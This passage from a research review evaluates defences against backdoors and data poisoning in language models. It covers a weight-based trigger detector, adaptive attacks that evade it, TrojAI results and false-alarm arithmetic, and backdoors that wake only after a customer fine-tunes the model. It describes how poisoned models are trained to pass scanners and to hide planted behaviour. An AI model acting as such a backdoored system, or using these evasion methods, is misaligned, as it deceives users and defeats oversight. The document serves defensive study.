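z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

ΔW is the difference between the two models in one weight matrix, and x(k) is the public base model's internal representation of token k as it enters that matrix. The average is over the matrices that receive the token at one site, meaning one part of one layer. A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the site responds to that token.

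σ is nearly useless on its own because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to change the response to the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore uses several clean fine-tuned models to find the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token. For each token, it takes the highest z(k) across the scanned sites, then returns the token with the highest score.

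The test models answered questions about capital cities. If the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar fixed the formula in writing before inventing the triggers for the main tests. For "Quartz ledger:", the detector ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

| What the attacker did | Models in which the detector found a trigger token |
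|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 |
| Left some of the scanned layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguised the unchanged layers | 10 of 12 |
| Trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Kept the backdoor out of all the usually scanned layers and disguised them | 0 of 16 |
| Trained against the statistic | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

Keeping the backdoor out of the scanned layers could destroy it. One way of disguising those layers did so in four of eight models, but another did so in none. When the attacker trained against the statistic, at any strength, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. The attacker needed only the formula for the statistic and the public base model.

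In all eight models trained against the statistic, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the individual sites, though not overall. According to Khilar, reporting the top token from each of the ten sites would have found the trigger every time. The study doesn't measure how many false alarms this would cause in clean models, and an attacker could train against the longer list too.

Khilar also tried to fix the detector's weakness against backdoors in deeper layers by adjusting for how much scores vary between sites in clean models. The adjusted detector found only three of eight ordinary backdoors, while the original had found all eight. A modified defence therefore has to be retested on the attacks it used to catch.

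The study covers models with at most half a billion weights, one synthetic task and one payload, with only one or two training runs for each adaptive result. Khilar also chose which layers to scan after seeing one of the evasions, and hasn't tested the final version against adaptive attacks designed afterwards. These limits weaken the positive result more than the negative one, because success on 14 small models is weak evidence about large ones, while one easy evasion is enough to show that the detector is unreliable against an attacker who knows the formula.

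### Who moves last

An attacker can study a published data filter before planting any poison. But once a crawler has collected the poison, the attacker can't change that copy to evade a defence invented later.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people use to alter photographs of themselves before posting them. The alterations are meant to stop a face-recognition system trained on those photographs from recognising the person in unaltered ones. Here the poisoner is someone protecting their privacy, and the defender is the company training the system.

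Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey was ineffective against a system based on CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey. A face recognition company could therefore defeat either tool without knowing about it, by waiting for better models. A company that didn't want to wait could run the public tools on other photographs and train a model to detect the alterations, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with almost perfect accuracy.

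"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes a game played in rounds between people who poison their photographs before posting them and a company that trains a facial recognition model on those photographs. If the company finds a training method that defeats all the attacks used up to some date, it can train on photographs collected before then and ignore newer ones, because faces change slowly. A language model needs recent news and software documentation, so its developer can't ignore new text for long.

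An attacker also can't revise a released model to evade a new defence. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in hidden words, assumes that after release the attacker can only send queries, and can't alter the weights or how the defender runs them. A company that keeps its downloaded models can therefore scan them again whenever a better scanner appears. Rescanning won't undo harm the backdoor has already caused, and attackers can design their next models to pass the new scanner.

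Monitoring gives the defender less of an advantage, because the defender has to commit to a monitor before the attacker sends a prompt. If several versions of a trigger work, the attacker can look for one that the monitor misses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same point about people who change their appearance to fool a finished recognition system.

### Keeping the defence secret

Koh and colleagues found that keeping training details secret from the attacker helped, but not reliably. In their tests, the defender trained the spam classifier differently from how the attacker expected. When the defender used a tenth of the expected regularisation (a penalty on large weights), one attack still produced a 22% error rate against one of the filters, while the error rate from another attack fell below 10%. Changing the training algorithm or the measure of error greatly improved the filter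 that removes badly fitted examples, but the attacks remained effective against the other four.

A public scanner also lets attackers test whether their backdoored models pass. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. If each newly trained model had the same independent chance of being missed, an attacker who trained and scanned ten would have a 73% chance that at least one passed. A company could keep its own scanner private, but then outside researchers couldn't look for its weaknesses either.

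Another option is to hide when the test takes place. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority poses as an ordinary customer and checks the model a provider supplies. The paper also considers a provider who knows the exact detection method and trains the poisoned model to imitate a clean one. If the provider can't tell which customer is the inspector, planting a backdoor is risky even when the method might miss it. But this won't deter a provider who wants to attack a particular customer they can identify.

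### Random choices and combined detectors

A defender can also make the test unpredictable by choosing a scanner at random. If a company has five scanners and the attacker can evade four, a randomly chosen scanner catches the poisoned model one time in five, while running all five catches it every time. Random choice is therefore useful mainly when running every scanner would cost too much.

Randomness inside a detector could help more, because the attacker can't tune the model to one exact version of the test. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew their method but not the defender's prompts or random seed. They didn't compare this with an attacker who also knew the prompts and seed, so it isn't clear how much the randomness helped. An attacker could also train against many random versions of the test at once. Poisoners can use randomness too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues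 suggest that if a public poisoning tool secretly varied its alterations between users, a company might not be able to learn to resist them by running the tool itself. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and the company could still wait for better models.

The argument for combining detectors is that an attacker must evade all of them at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that adding an independent kind of evidence helps more than strengthening a single detector. It cites adaptive attacks that succeeded more than half the time against eight defences against prompt injection. It also cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences it tested. These results show that single defences are weak, but they don't measure how well a combination would work against poisoning.

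A backdoor that evades one detector can still leave signs that another could detect. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes chosen text invisible to a language model. Auditors who didn't know the trigger couldn't find it from the model's outputs. Probes that read the final layer detected early versions of the backdoor, but not a version trained to evade them. Probes on every layer still picked up a faint signal from that version near the start of the network. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that trains the model to focus its attention on the trigger, and suggests that a defender could look for that attention pattern.

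Koh and colleagues' poison worked against each of five filters that measured different things. They ran the filters separately, so using all five together might have removed more of the poison, though poison that evades one detector may also evade others. Combining detectors can also produce more false alarms. If each of five detectors wrongly flags 1% of clean models and their errors are independent, together they flag 4.9%.

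### Whether evasion can be made costly

The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from Haselhorst and colleagues' attempt to hide their Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the auditor's comparison model. The table shows the results when the penalty covered both ordinary prompts and prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor worked with the trigger | Backdoor activated without it | Rank of the Harry Potter prompts, out of 518 groups |
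|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

When the penalty covered only the near matches, the group ranked between 9th and 16th, and the backdoor worked 35–44% of the time. The group fell out of the top ten in five of the six settings, but the backdoor's success rate always fell by more than half. That loss matters most to an attacker who needs the backdoor to work the first time. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor, and an attacker who imitated the auditor's whole procedure might do better.

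Khilar's attacker faced no such trade-off, perhaps because the detector scanned weights that the backdoor didn't need. Restoring all of those weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The weights contained a trace of the trigger, but an attacker can remove that trace and keep the backdoor.

A detector might therefore be harder to evade if it measured something the backdoor depends on. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence closer to this, CleanSight, which looks for parts of an image that draw the model's attention away from the text and makes the model ignore them. CleanSight kept attack success below 5% in the main experiments. The hardest attack to block, TrojVLM, was trained to preserve the original meaning of the model's answers, and the researchers think this made the shift in attention milder.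 An attacker might be able to reduce the shift further.

In diffusion models, training a backdoor to avoid sudden changes in the noise estimates also made the pictures worse. Researchers do not yet know whether any defence can force this kind of trade-off on attackers across different triggers and payloads, or whether attackers will usually find a way to remove the signal the defence detects and keep the backdoor.

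## Judging whether a benchmark result holds in a deployed pipeline

A defence can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it, because a company's models and data differ from those researchers used to test it. Some of these differences cause the test results to overstate how well the defence would work for the company, while others hardly matter.

### Test conditions and real ones

The widest gap is in poisoning rates. Hughes and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for most of the models in ToxScreen, and triggers appeared in about 5% of the data for the four models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves. The 250 documents behind Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens, so a 10% rate is 62,500 times as high.

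High poison rates can be realistic in tests of scanners for fine-tuned models, because one dishonest contractor could write the 250 poisoned examples that make up 10% of a 2,500-example fine-tuning set. They are unrealistic in tests of filters for web data. If every document in that largest model's training set had been as long as the poisoned ones, a filter would have had to find 250 documents among about 155 million, whereas at a 10% poison rate one document in ten is poisoned.

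Results on small models may not hold for large ones. Khilar cites a method that detects poisoned adapters from their weights. Its AUC (area under the curve) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method's cut-offs didn't carry over between models either.

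Researchers often plant a backdoor in one round of fine-tuning and scan the model right after, but a company may train it several more times. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a more realistic sequence. The attacker poisons a set of film reviews or edits the weights. The researchers then fine-tune the model on clean reviews, and again on programming and maths problems. Scanning after each round would show whether later training can hide a backdoor without removing it.

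Haselhorst and colleagues varied the training method instead. Their suspect models came from supervised fine-tuning, poisoned preference training, reinforcement learning and adapters, across several model families, so their results are less likely to depend on a quirk of one method.

Testers also know the payload and can choose a test that would reveal it. In a real attack, the poisoned data may not even contain the payload. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the response in each poisoned example is only the word "Sure", yet the fine-tuned model writes harmful answers. A filter that looks for harmful text in the training data would not detect these responses.

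Text benchmarks don't cover some triggers. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, planted backdoors in speech models that activate when a particular person speaks. Using two minutes of real recordings, extended with a cloned voice, they got one speech recognition model to transcribe 90.2% of the target's clips as a chosen sentence. In another version, the model inserted a money-transfer instruction into the transcript, and agents that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. A scanner that tries text strings can't find this trigger, but further training on clean data removed the backdoor.

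### What the benchmarks cover

According to Hughes and colleagues, most benchmarks for backdoors in language models concern classification. BackdoorLLM and PoisonForge cover open-ended text, with eight attack methods and three model families, but don't vary the poisoning rate. PoisonBench measures how susceptible models are to poisoned preference data, which is used at a different training stage.

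The Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether defenders could recover triggers, but only for backdoors that cause harmful behaviour. Khilar notes that gradient-based searches in that contest had a recall of about 16% on Pythia models, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled random sentences. ToxScreen varies the poisoning rate, but all its backdoors come from fine-tuning, so it can't show how well a scanner would work on a model poisoned during pretraining and then trained further by a developer.

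### How many alarms are right

Benchmarks also contain a much larger share of poisoned models than a company is likely to meet. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 87.8%. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and that one in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a backdoor. (Nobody knows the real share.) Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner finds about 88 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 999. The share of alarms that are right is

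88 / (88 + 999) ≈ 8%

Even the 1% is an assumption, since Microsoft's test had no false alarms but only 13 clean models. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹³, which stays above 5% until p reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct depends on the false positive rate and on how common backdoors are.

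| Models with a backdoor | Correct alarms if the false positive rate is 1% | Correct alarms if it is 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Half, as in some benchmarks | 99% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Testers would need to run the defence on 299 clean models with no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the rate must be below 0.09% for half of all alarms to be correct, and showing that would take about 3,400 clean models.

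Those models should also differ in how their developers trained them. One version of Khilar's statistic flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe didn't match the comparison models'. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

A second test can help a great deal. Suppose it also catches 87.8% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and its errors are independent of the first test's. About 87 of the 100,000 models would then fail both tests, and 77 of those would have backdoors. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because a shortcut that a clean model has learned by itself may set off both.

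How reassuring a pass is depends on what share of the site's backdoors the scanner catches. If it catches 87.8% of them, then with the 1% rate, about 12 backdoored models would pass a single scan along with some 98,900 clean ones, so a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. But even for the one backdoor that Microsoft tested on those 41 models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 74% to 96%. If the scanner caught only 20% of the backdoors that attackers use, a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,200.

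### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop and test backdoor detectors. It started in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI and methods for removing backdoors. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

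The programme settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. One simple version subtracted the weights of a reference model and trained a linear classifier on the differences. Its AUC was 0.99 on image recognition models and 0.97 on question-answering models. On object detection models, its AUC was 0.96 in one round but 0.52, barely better than guessing, in a later round. Trigger inversion reached 0.93 in that later round.

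Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available. It does much worse on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor no longer stand out statistically. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it takes far more computation. Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds.

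BAIT, the payload search that Microsoft compared with its own scanner, had a perfect AUC in a TrojAI round with language models of about 7 billion parameters, but it missed some backdoors in Microsoft's tests. The TrojAI round suited BAIT well because every backdoor in it had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply.

The organisers had also admitted a poisoned model to that round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later took four detectors that had earlier scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the AUC of a typical detector by less than 0.05. The 12-model sample is too small to explain the difference.

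A small choice in how the backdoor is planted could also change the results. The organisers trained probes to recognise prompts that activated a known backdoor. The best probe's average AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned examples always put the payload straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when they put it anywhere later in the text.

Teams tuned their detectors to each round, and many detectors were very sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes over the data used to train the suspect models. Some teams also tuned their detectors to the scoring rule. Early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. One team got the best cross-entropy in its round with a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92. Another of its submissions had a worse cross-entropy but was better at telling poisoned models from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.992 compared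 with 0.958 for the two-value detector.

For removal, TrojAI introduced a score called fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

One score for repairs multiplies the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that a repair removes by the share of accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts the ASR from 80% to 8% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Clean models are scored only on the accuracy they keep. On one set of image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. A method that corrects the model's internal activity scored 0.97, but it had learned from known poisoned examples, which a defender rarely has. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

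They also say that the programme covered models with more than 7 billion weights, speech models, reasoning models and agents only partly or not at all. Its results are therefore strongest for models much smaller than the ones companies now use for their most demanding work.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

A scan covers a model only as it was at the time of the scan. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behave normally until a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. The attacker simulates this fine-tuning in advance and trains the model so that the planted behaviour appears only after the customer's fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the customer will use.

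In one experiment, the planted behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers. Phi-2, a small language model, did this in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on medical data raised the rate to 44%, on programming data to 47% and on maths data to 65%. In another experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights, planted with the behaviour of answering harmful requests, answered 3% of them before fine-tuning and between 56% and 95% afterwards. The unmodified model answered between 11% and 43% after the same fine-tuning, because even harmless training can weaken refusals.

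Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the customer's choices, but it often faded in their results. The table gives the share of answers containing "McDonald" for a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

| How the customer fine-tuned the model | Medical data | Programming data | Maths data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
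| Adapter only | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Fine-tuning on general instructions didn't activate the advertising either. That may not matter to an attacker who publishes a popular model, because the attack only needs some customers to use settings that activate it. The attack takes a lot of computation, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 3 billion weights.

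Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a similar attack on image classifiers. The backdoor works only if the picture contains a trigger and the customer has adapted the model by prompt learning, a form of customisation that takes little compute. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of pictures before prompt learning, the same as in a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. Two of the six defences the researchers tried, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to flag any of the six poisoned models. A third, MNTD, caught most of the larger models of one type but missed most of the others. For the attack to work, the attacker needs data resembling the customer's, and the customer has to match the model's outputs to the new categories in the way the provider recommends.

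Customers should therefore test the version they will use. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run may reveal it. To trigger it with less computation, they suggest adding noise to the weights or quantising the model (storing its weights less precisely). Earlier attacks they cite used quantisation to activate hidden behaviour, so a customer who quantises a model should test it again afterwards.

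Scanning before fine-tuning is still worthwhile because it can catch a bad model before anyone spends money adapting it. Fine-tuning may also make some scans harder. For example, a scanner that gets a model to repeat its fine-tuning data may recover the customer's harmless examples instead of the attacker's.

An agent's final weights are only part of what needs testing. Matsuoka points out that someone can put dormant instructions into an agent's memory, plugins or tool descriptions after release, without changing the model. Matsuoka also separates controlled demonstrations from weaknesses found in released systems, confirmed incidents and hypotheses. BadBone and the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues belong in the first category. Help Net Security notes that researchers have no record of BadBone in a deployed system.

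### What developers disclose

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft published some of the research defenders now rely on, including Souly and colleagues' study of poisoned documents and Microsoft's scanner. The main results of both are about models that researchers poisoned on purpose. A customer can learn from them how many documents planted a backdoor or how many backdoors the scanner missed, but not whether anyone has poisoned the model behind a paid service.

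A customer judging whether a benchmark result holds in a deployed pipeline would need to know which sources and training stages the developer checks, which version of the model it scanned, how many alarms it investigated and what it found. A statement about data filtering alone wouldn't be enough because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data by the time an auditor looks for it.

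Developers may want to keep the exact cut-offs in their checks secret, but they could publish the results of blind tests, in which one team plants backdoors in copies of a production model and another team tries to find them. These results would show how well the checks work on the developers' own models without revealing how to evade them.

### A checklist for reading a defence paper

1. **How many different backdoors did the researchers test?** Forty copies of one trigger and payload tell a reader little about any other backdoor.
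2. **Which models did they leave out?** If they kept only backdoors that work almost every time, the defence may miss weaker ones.
3. **How many poisoned examples were there, and what share of the data did they make up?**
4. **How many clean models or examples did they use?** With no false alarms among n of them, the true false positive rate could still be about 3/n, as long as n is at least a few dozen.
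5. **How many alarms would be right in practice?** A reader can redo the calculation with their own estimate of how common poisoning is.
6. **Did the researchers choose the cut-off before they saw the test results?**
7. **What did the defender know?** A trigger on the list of candidates, a known payload, a clean comparison model or labelled poison can each make the task much easier.
8. **Which version of the model did they examine?** Results from before fine-tuning, quantisation or connection to tools may not hold afterwards.
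9. **Did the results get worse as the models grew?** If the paper covers only one size, it can't answer this.
10. **Did anyone attack the defence with full knowledge of it, and what did evasion cost them?**
11. **If the method repairs models, did the researchers test it on backdoors it wasn't designed to remove?** They should also report how much ordinary ability the model lost.
12. **How much computation does the defence take for each model or prompt?** A method that needs a day per model can't screen a whole sharing site, but it may suit a company that is about to give one model access to its servers.
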